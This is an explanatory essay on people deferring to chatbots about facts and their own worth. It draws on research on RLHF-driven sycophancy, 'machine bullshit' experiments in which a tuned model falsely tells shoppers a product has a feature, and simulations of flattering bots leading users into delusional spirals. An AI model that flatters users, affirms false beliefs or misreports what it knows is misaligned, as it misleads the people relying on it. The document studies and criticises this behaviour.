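# Treating a fluent AI system as an authority on what is real and what a person is worth: risks, evidence and safeguards

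## What it means to treat a chatbot as an authority

People treat a chatbot as an authority when they let its answer settle a question that they would otherwise have judged for themselves or taken to another person. A chatbot here is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure covers every kind of use, from recipes to computer code, and doesn't show how many people defer to the answers. But some of those users ask what is real or what they are worth, and a wrong answer to those questions can influence them considerably before anything corrects it.

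In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot late at night that the same grey car has stood opposite her flat on three evenings, and that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the office kitchen. She asks whether this is really happening. The chatbot replies in four orderly paragraphs that her observations fit together, that coincidence is a weak explanation and that she is right to trust her instincts. She has let a program weigh the evidence when all it has is what she typed. The car may belong to a neighbour's new boyfriend, which she could check by asking her neighbours.

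In the other exchange, a man who has just lost his second job in two years asks the chatbot whether he is a failure. It replies that he is not, and that asking the question so honestly takes unusual strength. This is kind, and it may help him on a bad night. But he has left more for the chatbot to decide than the woman did, because answering his question requires first deciding what he might have failed at, by whose measure and over how many years. The chatbot chose that standard and judged him by it, based on one paragraph about his life. A reply that he was a failure would have had the same basis.

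In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They use the term "authority projection" for when a user treats the AI's judgement as superior to their own. They rate "you're the expert on this" as mild, "you know better than me" as moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe. Merely asking a question does not count, but the woman with the grey car would be projecting authority if she let the reply overrule her own doubts. They say authority projection is one of several conditions that may raise a conversation's "disempowerment potential", a rating of how far the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A high rating does not establish that anybody was harmed, and they found the severe forms rare.

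The tendency is at least sixty years old. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at MIT that searched a typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence by rule, so that "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, a role in which a program can seem competent without knowing anything about the world. ELIZA was a general platform, and another of its scripts taught mathematics (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025). Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told how his secretary, who knew she was typing to a machine, asked him after a few sentences to leave the room. He explained that users supply the understanding themselves, by crediting the program with knowledge and insight that it lacks. He later wrote, in a passage that Berry and Ciston (2024)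 reproduce, that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This evidence is only an anecdote and an impression, and Berry and Ciston add that archive drafts differ from the published dialogue, which Weizenbaum probably assembled from several conversations. Weizenbaum also worried that an illusion of understanding might become an illusion "of judgment deserving of credibility". That worry is relevant to later chatbots because they answer questions, whereas ELIZA mostly asked them.

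### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process, several hundred times for a four-paragraph reply.

The probabilities come from training, which begins with predicting the next token in existing text (pre-training). The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have scored higher. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, since absorbing some chemistry helps it predict chemistry textbooks. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the sentences aren't labeled true or false,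 so the model receives only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes all but disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none, so the model can only produce something in the form of a date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A chatbot's prose is good on every subject because the patterns that make a paragraph read well are the same for tax law as for a stranger's marriage. The model can therefore write well even about topics on which it has learned almost nothing.

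After pre-training alone, a language model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate program, the reward model, to score any answer by predicting what raters would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers while limiting how much it changes. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic material generated from written specifications of good conduct, but that human feedback is still central.

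Tuning can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that later training does this by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none, so the model that guesses scores higher over thousands of test questions.

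Current AI systems search the web, cite sources and work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they are right far more often than the chatbots of a few years ago. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 produced significantly fewer confident falsehoods than earlier models, though it still produced some. As mistakes become rarer, people have less reason to look for them. Someone who finds a mistake in every third answer keeps checking, but someone who has found only one in fifty has learnt that checking mostly wastes time and will probably stop. The next wrong answer will have the same neat structure and footnotes as the right ones.

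### Why ratings can reward agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts support. Language models often become more sycophantic after RLHF, even though nothing in RLHF mentions agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which this happens.

The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

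P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a user has stated something false, and raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects 60 per cent of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. That is a slight lean. Tuning then reweights the language model's answers. In the idealised case,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

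where β stands for how hard the developers push towards high scores. With one answer of each kind, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power β. If the untuned model agreed with the mistake 30 per cent of the time, it will agree 39 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 68 per cent at β = 4. The percentages are invented for illustration, but the formulas are the ones that Shapira and colleagues analyse, and they show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the product.

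The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before tuning. If the untuned model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same push at β = 4 would raise that to about 5 per cent. The distortion is therefore greatest where the untuned model had no strong tendency either way. Questions about a person's character seem likely to be among these cases, although this goes a little beyond the theorems, which concern beliefs that are definitely false.

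Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual quiz questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When they then had a model generate more and more candidate answers and kept only the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Human feedback therefore makes models more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and a user has no way to tell which kind they have asked. Commercial companies' own reward models might favour agreement more or less than the public ones.

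Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favour agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the prompt writer's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They leave this as a conjecture, but the person who presses a chatbot's thumbs-up button is usually the one who wrote the prompt.

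A chatbot can flatter users without agreeing with anything they have claimed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, introduced the term social sycophancy for affirmation of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them. This reply literally contradicts the user, so a test that counted only agreement with stated claims would classify it as independent. Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated such answers as better, and the next round of training may use those ratings.

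### Fluency, confidence, accuracy and sincerity

People who speak fluently about a subject often know it, so fluency is a useful clue to knowledge. Someone who talks easily and precisely about boilers, for example, has usually worked with them. The clue fails with a language model, because pre-training makes it fluent on all subjects, and fluency means only that a text is smooth, well formed and easy to read.

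A chatbot's confidence can mean how firmly it words an answer, such as "certainly" rather than "possibly", or the probability that the model's computation gives to the answer, which the user normally never sees. The wording can be firm even when the probability is low. Accuracy is whether the answer is true, and an answer can be true or false whether its wording is firm or hesitant. Readers still respond to the wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports heavy reliance on confidently phrased answers in every language it studied. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe the general error as mistaking stylistic polish for reliability, and list citations and an assertive tone among the features that encourage it.

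Sincerity is whether a speaker means what they say. When a friend praises a manuscript, the writer wonders whether the friend is being honest or just nice, and knows from experience how to probe. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot means anything, but the answer may not matter much to the person reading its praise, since even a perfectly sincere friend can have poor taste. A chatbot produces the words "I honestly think this is good" token by token, like the rest of its output, so they add no evidence about the manuscript.

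### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of somebody or something. Trustworthiness is whether the source deserves that attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish both from reliance, which is what a person does with an answer. The three don't always occur together. For example, a user in a hurry may act on advice they half distrust, and a user who thinks well of chatbots may still check everything.

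Over-trust is relying on a source more than its reliability on a particular question justifies. A chatbot may deserve nearly complete reliance when it corrects grammar, but very little when it guesses a husband's motives from a three-sentence description. Over-trust therefore has little to do with how often someone uses a chatbot. A programmer can ask for code forty times a day without over-trusting the chatbot if they test every piece, while someone who asks once whether their spouse is having an affair, and moves out because of the answer, has over-trusted it. People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice because it came from a machine, which Ibrahim and colleagues treat as a real problem.

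In Sharma and colleagues' framework, deference to a chatbot is harmful when a person comes away with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. Deference is not harmful in itself, but it creates room for harm. They compare it with the position of a patient, who has to rely on a doctor both for treatment and for an understanding of what is wrong, which is why doctors have ethical training and rules about the patient's interests. A related but slower change is displacement, in which use of an AI system replaces a person's own judgement or the help of other people. Displacement may be well under way when a man stops ringing his sister because the chatbot is always available, but following one answer too readily is not enough to count.

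### Questions of fact and verdicts on worth

The woman's question is a factual one. The car has an owner, the colleagues were talking about something, and a patient person could find out a fair part of this. Checking may be slow or embarrassing, and other people's motives are harder to establish than a number plate, but it is clear what would make an answer wrong.

A verdict on worth is a statement by an AI system about a user's value, goodness, ability, attractiveness or importance. Usually there is no agreed test for it. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast medicine and programming, where outcomes eventually expose a bad answer, with life choices and ethical judgements, where over-reliance is harder to detect and possibly more consequential. Cheng and colleagues observe that because personal and social questions "lack ground truth", neither users nor developers can easily judge whether a single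 reply was sycophantic. Developers can reward a model for reaching the correct answer when there is one. Otherwise, they can fall back on written principles or on whether people liked the reply, but rewarding replies that people like can teach the model to flatter.

The two kinds of question overlap, because many questions about worth have a factual part that can be tested. A musician who asks "Am I talented?" is partly asking whether an orchestra would hire them, and they can audition to find out. The man who lost his jobs could find out whether his last employer dismissed the whole department. He would still have to judge how to value his life, and the chatbot is no better equipped to do that than he is.

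A factual question can also become untestable. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users who believed they were under surveillance repeatedly asked "am I crazy?", took each reassurance as proof, and built an account in which every new event counted as confirmation. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind, in which a user grows increasingly certain of a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming. If the woman with the grey car comes to see her neighbour's denial as part of the plot, she can no longer check her belief by knocking on the door and asking.

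## Arguments about when deferring to an AI is reasonable

Everyone believes a great deal on other people's word. Patients take tablets without checking the chemistry, and travellers rely on train timetables. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone when it is so much better informed about a subject that the person does well to take its word. Most of their work concerns human experts and institutions, but the conditions they propose for this authority apply fairly directly to chatbots, which easily meet some of them.

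### Believing something because an authority believes it

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defends a strong form of deference called pre-emption, in which the belief of a recognised authority replaces the person's other reasons on the matter instead of being weighed alongside them. Either of two judgments can justify this. The person may conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out themselves. Or they may judge that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive their own later reflection. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her earlier book, *Epistemic Authority*, quotes a further requirement called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe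 the opposite too.

People can use content-independence, which means accepting an answer whatever it says, to check whether they are treating a chatbot as an authority. The man who asked a chatbot whether he was a failure can ask himself whether he would have accepted a yes. If he would have accepted only a no, he was looking for comfort, which is fairly harmless as long as he knows it. If he would have accepted either answer, he was treating the chatbot as an authority, and he needs a reason to think its answer is reliable.

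The case for adopting an authority's view in place of one's own, rather than averaging the two, is largely arithmetical. Suppose a satnav picks the faster of two routes 90 per cent of the time, and a driver judging independently does so 70 per cent of the time. They will disagree on 34 per cent of trips, and the satnav will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. A driver who overrules it in half of them cuts their success rate from 90 per cent to 80. Zagzebski accepts that a navigation system can be an authority, so a chatbot's lack of a mind need not disqualify it from being one.

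The arithmetic no longer holds when the driver can see a flooded road that the satnav has no record of. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule that allows for such exceptions. He thinks some AI systems deserve to be treated as authorities, and cites reading medical scans as one task where they sometimes outperform doctors. But he wants users to treat the output as one weighty reason alongside their own. He says they should normally defer, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He worries that AI systems give few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge.

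When none of the four situations applies, Lange's rule and Zagzebski's lead to the same decision, but personal questions nearly always fall under Lange's exceptions. The woman who asked about the grey car knows her street, her colleagues and how badly she has been sleeping, while the chatbot has only a couple of sentences. Nobody has validated its answers to questions such as why two people stopped talking in a kitchen.

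She does no better under Zagzebski's truth condition, because trying to work it out herself includes asking the neighbours. The condition that a belief survive reflection looks easier to meet, but that is a weakness, since a belief that explains away every objection survives reflection very well. Zagzebski replies that other people and events keep intruding, so that "we cannot get away with living the life of a coherent paranoid". This is reassuring about someone who spends the day among people who disagree with her, but less so if she takes each disagreement home to a chatbot that helps her explain it away.

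Zagzebski also replied to the philosopher Arnon Keren, who objected that a believer who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgement. Zagzebski answered that the expert can also declare the evidence inconclusive, and that people do best by following the expert in this too. This reply depends on the adviser admitting ignorance at the right moments. Language models are weak at this, because common methods of scoring them give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

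### Choosing an adviser without being an expert

All this assumes that people can tell who is reliable. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject directly could decide which of two disagreeing supposed experts to believe. In an early example, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A chatbot that tells a woman why the car outside her flat is there cannot see the car either, however well it describes cars.

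Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

Novices can rarely check the technical premises of an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise. He is warier of speed and smoothness, which debaters and coached witnesses can learn, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Chatbots can answer objections quickly and smoothly on either side of most disputes, so their doing so is little evidence of expertise. But a user can ask a chatbot to explain every premise in plain words, repeatedly if necessary, which few human experts have time to do, and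 then check the premises that an outsider can check.

Agreement is worth less than it seems, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Suppose that X believes a claim H and that Y then agrees. How much Y's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is false)

If the ratio is 1, Y adds nothing. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector". A guru's slavish followers are the obvious example, but Y need not always agree with X. Someone who agrees with X 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if they are equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong.

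For a chatbot user, X is the user and Y is the chatbot. The chatbot's agreement then counts only to the extent that it would have been less likely to agree if she were wrong. Goldman allows that Y can rely on X's account and still pass this test, by looking for objections that X missed and finding answers to them. A chatbot that works through the innocent explanations for a parked car before taking a side comes closer to passing than one that starts with reassurance. But if the woman would have typed the same sentences whether or not anyone was watching her, the chatbot has the same text to work from in both cases. It is then equally likely to agree in either case, so the ratio is 1 however good the model is. The chatbot can still help her by pointing out how little those sentences prove.

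Asking a second chatbot provides some further evidence, but probably less than asking a second witness, because developers train different models on overlapping text by similar methods. Goldman notes that human experts in one field also often share influences, even when they have never met.

In Goldman's account, credentials are an indirect form of agreement among experts, because established experts certify that a newcomer knows the field. Test scores can partly serve this purpose for a chatbot in law or medicine, but they measure knowledge of a subject rather than acquaintance with the person asking, and no exam certifies anyone to judge whether a particular stranger is a good father.

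In discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, because interests can bias sincere judgements. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressures. This applies better to a program that reads scans than to a consumer chatbot. The chatbot's maker wants customers to come back, and tuning the chatbot on users' ratings can make its answers serve that interest.

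Goldman considers track record perhaps the best evidence of all, and it is where chatbots do best. Most people cannot check an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, a user who knows nothing about plumbing or Python can see that the tap has stopped dripping and that the program runs. Regular users can build up a long record of this kind in a few months. That record supports a good deal of trust in a chatbot's plumbing advice, but very little in its claims about a husband's motives, where the truth may never come out, and none in its judgment of whether someone is lovable, because no later event will show whether it was right.

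### Bullshit and indifference to truth

Another objection is that language models fail as authorities before anyone consults their track record, because truth plays no part in how they produce text. It draws on Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which argues that a liar needs a view about the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't bother with one. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. In one of his examples, Fania Pascal told Ludwig Wittgenstein after a tonsil operation that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel awful, but on Frankfurt's reading she had offered a description without caring whether it was accurate.

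*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this to the tuning of models on human ratings (RLHF). Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and the paper concludes that this creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that a truer answer would score no higher. This overstates the problem, because when Shapira and colleagues scored pairs of answers with public reward models, the answers that corrected a user's mistake scored higher on most prompts. Developers can also reward correct answers directly.

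Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the charge into a measurement. They compare p, the probability that a model gives to a statement when they put it as a multiple-choice question, with y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

A model that affirms what it rates as probable scores near 0. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because lies depend on what the liar believes is true. A score near 1 means that the model's claims have little relation to its own probability estimates, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

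In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, a model advised shoppers on the cheapest of three products. Its private information showed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or was blank on that point. Before tuning, Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, claimed that the feature was present in 12 per cent of cases where it was absent and 21 per cent where the information was blank. After RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the figures were 68 and 85 per cent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less likely to report the truth, though not much worse at identifying it.

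This is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can produce indifference. It is also evidence that language models are not indifferent by nature, because the untuned model reported its information correctly in most cases. The model is small and dated, and commercial developers mix several kinds of reward, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that a system which checks its drafts against outside sources, or retrieves its answers from them, is not bullshitting, even when the sources are wrong. Because a program without a mind may be incapable of being indifferent to truth in the ordinary sense, she defines bullshitting by procedure. A model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the content is true. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the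 time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 with a crowd of photographers. A month later it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the event. Fisher does not treat this as proof of a lasting change, because other users could still obtain false stories.

Many chatbots now do search and check, and Fisher's reply seems right for factual questions. Her standard is low, though, since a system that consults a bad website meets it. It also gives little help with questions of worth. A chatbot can look up John Major and find no mention of a pond, but it has no source to consult on whether the man who lost his jobs is a failure, so only its training on what people like to read is left to shape the answer.

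### Taking moral views on trust

People sometimes ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to miss a brother's wedding. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should settle such questions by deferring to someone else, even someone reliable.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath observes that nobody thinks less of a person for trusting a weather forecast, but there seems to be something wrong with a person who has all the relevant facts and still believes that an act is wrong only because somebody said so. She confines the puzzle to this "pure" case, since relying on someone for the facts behind a moral question is ordinary and sensible. McGrath has also drawn attention to the lack of an independent check on moral expertise. A forecast can eventually be checked against the weather, but people can usually assess a moral adviser only by using the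 moral judgement they were unsure of in the first place, so Goldman's best kind of evidence is mostly missing.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that people who simply defer to others on moral questions miss out on understanding. Her character Eleanor has always enjoyed meat. A friend she knows is reliable tells her that eating it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she does not understand why. For Hills, that understanding includes being able to explain the reason in her own words and to reach the right conclusion in a similar case. Without it, Eleanor cannot justify herself to others, and she does not act for the reasons that make her behaviour good. Hills does not object to asking for advice and then weighing it.

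Zagzebski disagrees about belief. She holds that people may take moral beliefs on authority under the same conditions as other beliefs. But she too says that testimony cannot supply moral understanding, although other people can help someone reach it. They differ on how much a correct belief is worth without understanding. The brother might reasonably say that it is worth a lot, because an apology made on good advice still reaches him. This defence depends on the advice being good, and a chatbot gets only one side of the quarrel and may favour the user. A user who asks it what the brother would say, and then decides for himself, loses much less than one who asks it to decide.

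### Approval and self-worth

People care about verdicts on their worth for reasons beyond whether those verdicts are true. In *Self-Esteem as an Interpersonal Monitor* (1995), Mark Leary and colleagues proposed that self-esteem works as a "sociometer", a gauge of how far other people value and accept someone. On this theory, a drop in self-esteem prompts a person to repair their standing before others exclude them. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that they would work either with a group or alone, and that either the other members' preferences or a random draw had decided their assignment. Exclusion lowered participants' self-esteem when they thought the others had chosen it, but not when they thought it was random.

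On Leary's theory, acceptance matters because other people could have withheld it. A chatbot accepts anyone who opens the app, so its warmth is no more evidence of a person's standing than the random draw was. The person's self-esteem may rise anyway, and experiments on self-image have begun to test whether it does.

Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe, in *Contingencies of Self-Worth* (2001), add that people stake their self-esteem on different things, such as exam results, appearance, virtue or the approval of others. A student whose self-esteem depends entirely on grades may shrug off a chatbot's compliments about her character but be badly misled by its praise of her essay. People who stake their self-esteem on approval seem to have the most reason to keep asking a chatbot what it thinks of them. Crocker and Wolfe did not study chatbots, so this is an inference from a theory about how people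 deal with one another.

How much a compliment tells anyone can be put in numbers, by the same reasoning that Goldman applies to agreement:

odds that the work is good, after praise = odds before × P(praise if good) / P(praise if poor)

Suppose a writer thinks her manuscript is equally likely to be good or poor, and a chatbot praises 95 per cent of good manuscripts and 90 per cent of poor ones. Its praise should raise her confidence that the manuscript is good only from 50 to 51 per cent. The same praise from an editor who praises 60 per cent of good manuscripts and 10 per cent of poor ones should raise it to 86 per cent. The chatbot's criticism would be more informative than its praise. It criticises poor work twice as often as good work, so criticism should lower her confidence from 50 to 33 per cent. Formal models of belief change deal with what happens when she asks repeatedly. The rates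 here are made up, but she can get a rough idea of the real ones by submitting a chapter she knows is bad, without saying so.

Praise can do some good even when it carries no information. Someone who can't sleep may feel better after reading it, and friends say kind things for the same purpose. The mistake is to treat the praise afterwards as evidence about the person praised.

### The adviser at hand

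Much of the argument so far compares the chatbot with a good adviser who has plenty of time, but late at night the actual alternatives may be an exhausted friend, an internet forum or nobody. Human experts are not always reliable either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements. This sweeping claim is hard to reconcile with Goldman's examples of mechanics and astronomers, whose successes anyone can verify. It is more convincing for predictions about relationships and careers, where feedback is so slow that an adviser can keep being wrong for decades.

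Friends and relatives also have interests. A mother may advise against a job abroad because she would miss her daughter, and a colleague may praise a business plan because he hopes to be hired. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, describes families who keep bringing up childhood mistakes and partners who quietly discourage any sign of independence. For someone surrounded by people like these, a chatbot could easily be the fairer judge. It can also explain a diagnosis repeatedly without tiring or charging more.

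A blanket rule against deferring to chatbots would leave some people worse off, but average accuracy is not the only thing to consider when comparing chatbots with other sources of advice. A friend who gives bad advice often sees the consequences and can take it back, whereas a chatbot usually gets no information about the outcome unless the user reports it. A book can be wrong, but every reader gets the same text, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a judgement on them personally, as a chatbot's user might. A biased friend misleads a handful of people, while a bias in a popular model affects everyone who asks it about that subject.

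### Learning about oneself from a chatbot

The blog post *On Bullshit* (Batista, 2020) quotes the closing lines of Frankfurt's essay of the same name, in which Frankfurt denies that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know and says that human natures are less stable than the natures of other things. If he is right, looking inward isn't enough, and people have good reason to want another view of themselves.

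Osler explains that people work out the story of their lives partly by telling it, and that listeners change the story by asking questions, doubting some parts and dwelling on others. A chatbot can take some of this role. Osler imagines telling Claude about a hard day at work and reading in reply that she was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation, which gives her a way of seeing the day that she might not have thought of. She sees value in this for lonely people, who may have nobody to tell, and for people with something embarrassing to discuss. Digital records can also help, even though they contain no judgment of the person. A mood diary that shows earlier depressions lifting after a few weeks gives a depressed person evidence that this one may lift too.

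She also describes two dangers. One is "narrative deference", the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for letting someone else take authority over one's life story. Users may defer to a chatbot because it seems impartial and well read, although its training text contains plenty of prejudice about which lives count as normal. The other is that the user has too much control. People can steer an agreeable chatbot into confirming almost any story by choosing what to disclose and rewording the question until they like the answer.

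A man describes a quarrel with his wife to an AI, leaves out what he said first, and asks whether he was unreasonable. The first reply is lukewarm, so he adds some detail about her temper. The next reply calls him patient, and he accepts this as an outsider's opinion, although he supplied nearly everything in it. Osler's sister would be harder to steer. Osler writes that if she called herself a quiet person, her sister, who knows her as bossy, might doubt it.

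## Formal models of how agreement misleads a careful user

The man who kept adding details about his wife's temper until the reply suited him was steering the chatbot, whether or not he noticed. In February 2026, two research groups tested whether only people who do this end up with false beliefs. Each group modelled a user who weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires, paired her with an agreeable chatbot, and calculated how her beliefs would change.

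She follows Bayes' rule, the formula behind the example of the praised manuscript. In its general form it takes one line:

odds after a fact = odds before × P(fact if the claim is true) / P(fact if the claim is false)

Suppose the woman with the grey car gives even odds that somebody is watching her. She then learns something that is 1.5 times as likely if somebody is watching as if nobody is. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

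The rule gives the right answer only if she has the right probabilities, and those depend on how she learned the fact. A report of a bad reaction to a vaccine is much weaker evidence that the vaccine is dangerous if the person who showed it to her went looking for the worst report than if they picked one at random.

### One round of the simulated conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but the user starts by giving each answer a 50 per cent probability. The conversation then runs in rounds of four steps.

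The user first states a view drawn at random from her current beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 per cent of rounds and says the opposite in the rest. The bot then privately samples two facts, which stand for the day's headlines. One might be a new study on vaccines and autism, the other a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it otherwise.

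Next the bot picks one fact to report. An impartial bot picks at random and reports the fact truthfully. A flattering bot picks whatever most strengthens the view the user has just voiced. It is not designed to lead her to any particular conclusion. If it is allowed to invent facts, it may report that the study found a link when the study found none. The user then updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins. The flattery rate is the share of rounds in which the bot flatters, and in the rest it is impartial.

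Since 3/5 is 1.5 times 2/5, each fact either multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false view by 1.5. If she starts at 50 per cent confidence, 11 more confirmations than disconfirmations take her to 98.9 per cent, and a twelfth takes her to 99.2. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false view within 100 rounds, so she needs 12 net confirmations. With an impartial bot, facts that support the false view turn up in 40 per cent of rounds whatever she says, so her chance of ever reaching 12 net confirmations is at most (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 per cent.

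A bot can flatter in every round while reporting only truths. When she voices the false view, it reports a fact that supports her unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears support for the false view in the other 64 per cent of those rounds. When she voices the true view, it reports a fact against her only if both facts point to the false view, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). At the start she voices each view half the time, so she hears support for the false view in 40 per cent of rounds (the average of 64 and 16), the same as with an impartial bot.

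The harm comes from a feedback loop. As she leans towards the false view, she voices it more often, and the bot more often replies with a true fact that supports it. Once she is more than about 71 per cent confident, supporting facts outnumber opposing ones and her confidence tends to keep rising. Starting from an even split, three net confirmations are enough to take her past that threshold. If the bot can invent facts and always flatters her, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the first view she happens to voice can determine which view she ends up holding.

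### Four simulated cases

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each flattery rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They compared a bot that can make things up with one that reports only truths. They also compared two kinds of user. The unaware user assumes the bot is impartial. The informed user knows it may flatter, and uses its replies to estimate both how often it does so and the answer to the question.

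| Bot | User | Highest rate of spirals | Flattery rates with more spirals than an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to invent | Unaware | 50 per cent | 0.1 and above |
| Truths only | Unaware | Roughly 15 per cent | 0.1 and above |
| Free to invent | Informed | At most about 1.5 per cent | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Truths only | Informed | At most about 1.5 per cent | 0.2 and above |

The 15 per cent figure is calculated from the probabilities above for a bot that flatters in every round. The 50 per cent figure is also for a bot that always flatters. That conversation contains no true information, so the unaware user becomes sure of one view or the other and is wrong half the time. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds and found spirals in 44.5 per cent of conversations at a flattery rate of 0.8.

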